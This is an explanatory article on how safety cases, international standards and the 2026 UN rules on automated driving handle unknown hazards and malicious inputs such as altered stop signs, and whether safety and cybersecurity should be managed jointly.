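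A low number of attacks is somewhat reassuring because it suggests that few people are both willing and able to cause a crash. But that number can rise within days if somebody publishes a method, while the frequency of fog or fallen branches on the same streets changes slowly. An attack on a shared server could also reach every car in the fleet at once, so miles driven are the wrong measure of experience with such attacks.

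Where driving records contain no attacks, a developer can run test attacks instead. If a hundred attempts with one method all failed in varied conditions, the upper bound on that method's success rate would be about 3%. The bound wouldn't apply to other methods, which a real attacker would look for.

### How a safety case argues beyond the record

Waymo says that, before releasing software, it uses a safety framework and a safety case to decide whether its cars are safe enough. It does not base that decision on its crash record, which it treats as a later check on the process.

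A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until test results or analysis can support each one. For example, to support the claim that a car will miss stop signs no more often than an agreed limit, engineers might argue that either the camera or the map will report the sign, and give test results for both. This argument holds only if the camera and the map seldom fail in the same place, which is doubtful at roadworks.

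The developer can monitor that assumption in service by counting how often the camera finds a stop sign missing from the map. If the count rises, something has weakened the argument, and engineers can investigate before a crash, even if they had not anticipated the cause. A safety case can therefore offer some protection against unlisted failures by identifying the assumptions those failures would break.

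Somebody also has to set the limit. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers can use under ISO 21448:

- the system is at least as good as what it replaces
- its benefits outweigh any new risks it brings
- its risk is as low as reasonably practicable
- it adds very little to the risk of death that people already face

The choice of test can change the result. A car twice as safe as the average driver passes the first test, but it fails the third if a cheap repair would prevent half of its remaining crashes.

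Three documents give more specific guidance. UL 4600 is an American standard for safety cases for vehicles that drive without supervision. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. ISO/TS 5083, from 2025, covers the design and testing of complete automated driving systems.

| Document | Unknown hazards | Malicious inputs |
|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Long lists of hazards to consider, and indicators that show when a claim no longer holds | Names the vulnerability of neural networks to adversarial examples, and requires a security plan but leaves its details to other standards |
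| ISO/PAS 8800 | Looks for gaps in training data and for weak performance outside it, and continues monitoring in service | Calls for robustness tests, but its scope is errors and inadequate outputs, with no mention of attackers |
| ISO/TS 5083 | Combines safe design, several kinds of testing and monitoring in the field | Outlines cybersecurity where it affects the safety of the driving system |

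Pavlitska and colleagues observe that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks, which is one reason for the newer documents. They conclude that the standards still don't fully cover the weaknesses of these networks. The boundary between safety and security can also move. The 2020 technical report that preceded ISO/TS 5083 had "safety and cybersecurity" in its title, but the new title mentions only safety.

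A safety case can fail because the people who write it already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe. UL 4600 requires an independent assessment for this reason. A reviewer with a security background might be especially useful, since security testers are used to looking for evidence that a system fails.

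### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted matching rules under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 lets a manufacturer obtain approval in one country and have others recognise it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries, including the United States, that use other systems. It has no direct effect on manufacturers until a country puts it into national law, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all of it, part of it or none.

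Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the treaty's members six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, CTV News reports.

The rules contain few fixed tests. They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring of the vehicles in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces reports of the UN sessions. UN News (2026) reports that authorities will audit the management system and that simulators and other test environments must meet strict credibility criteria. Vehicles must also store safety-relevant data.

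Connected Automated Driving reports that automated vehicles must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a stricter standard than the average human driver in Waymo's crash-rate comparison, because that average includes people who are drunk or looking at a phone. Waymo also compares its software with an unimpaired, attentive driver, but only in studies of how well each avoids a collision. It can't calculate a crash rate for that driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to apply the standard, provided they explain their choice, so two approved cars may have met quite different tests.

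In-service monitoring can include near misses as well as crashes. A European Commission presentation, described by GlobalAutoRegs, reported tests of safety indicators on recordings of ordinary drivers that contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Judged by the distance to the vehicle ahead, a randomly chosen crash looked more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. But normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms from such an indicator would be false. The indicator would also miss a dangerous pass through a junction when no other car was near.

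The forum is already discussing amendments. The European Commission has proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Britain has suggested considering requirements for what a car does when expected remote support is unavailable. Both would address events like the San Francisco power cut, which crash rates leave out. Britain has also found that Regulation 185 gives no specific method for assessing some of its requirements.

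### Separate or joint processes for safety and security

The UN rules link safety and cybersecurity but mostly leave them as separate processes. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, says the global regulation treats cybersecurity as a duty throughout a vehicle's life, consistent with UN Regulation 155, the existing cybersecurity rule. Cybersecurity has no separate entry in NHTSA's list of the draft global regulation's contents or in its list of topics being considered for new voluntary guidance, although the agency has published cybersecurity advice elsewhere.

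An incident-reporting proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat they identify that affects a safety-relevant control unit, in line with Regulation 155 where it applies. An altered stop sign doesn't interfere with a control unit in the usual sense, so a manufacturer might not report it as a cybersecurity threat. If the sign caused a crash, the manufacturer would probably report the crash to the authority as a safety incident, and possibly nobody would look for the person who altered the sign.

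There are good reasons to keep the processes separate. Regulation 155 also applies to ordinary cars, so merging it into rules for automated driving would leave manufacturers with two versions of the same duty. Safety engineers benefit from publishing what went wrong, whereas security engineers may need to keep a weakness secret until they have fixed it. The two groups also update their work for different reasons, since a newly published attack changes the security ratings but not the car or its roads. Separate teams can also check each other's work, and they are less likely to confuse how rare an object is with how much effort an attacker needs.

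The argument for joint work is that both teams may be examining the same weakness, and Pavlitska and colleagues say neither kind of analysis fully covers it alone. One team's remedy can also create problems for the other. A security patch to the camera software may need days of safety testing while the cars remain exposed, and a safe stop added to meet one team's needs may give an attacker an easy way to block a road. Somebody has to weigh these risks against each other, and two separate management systems may not give anyone that job.

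The Netherlands has proposed adding a management system for AI to the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover training data, model changes and monitoring without requiring a new approval for every model update. This could help with a poisoned training set, which is both a data-quality problem and an attack. It would also add another boundary between management systems where a hazard could be overlooked.

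A safety case can connect the processes without merging them. In the stop-sign example, the safety team could supply evidence of how often the camera and the map fail together by chance, and the security team could supply evidence of how hard it is for an attacker to make both fail together. Each team would keep its own methods and ratings, but the claim that the car stops would need both sets of evidence and would have to be reviewed again if either changed.
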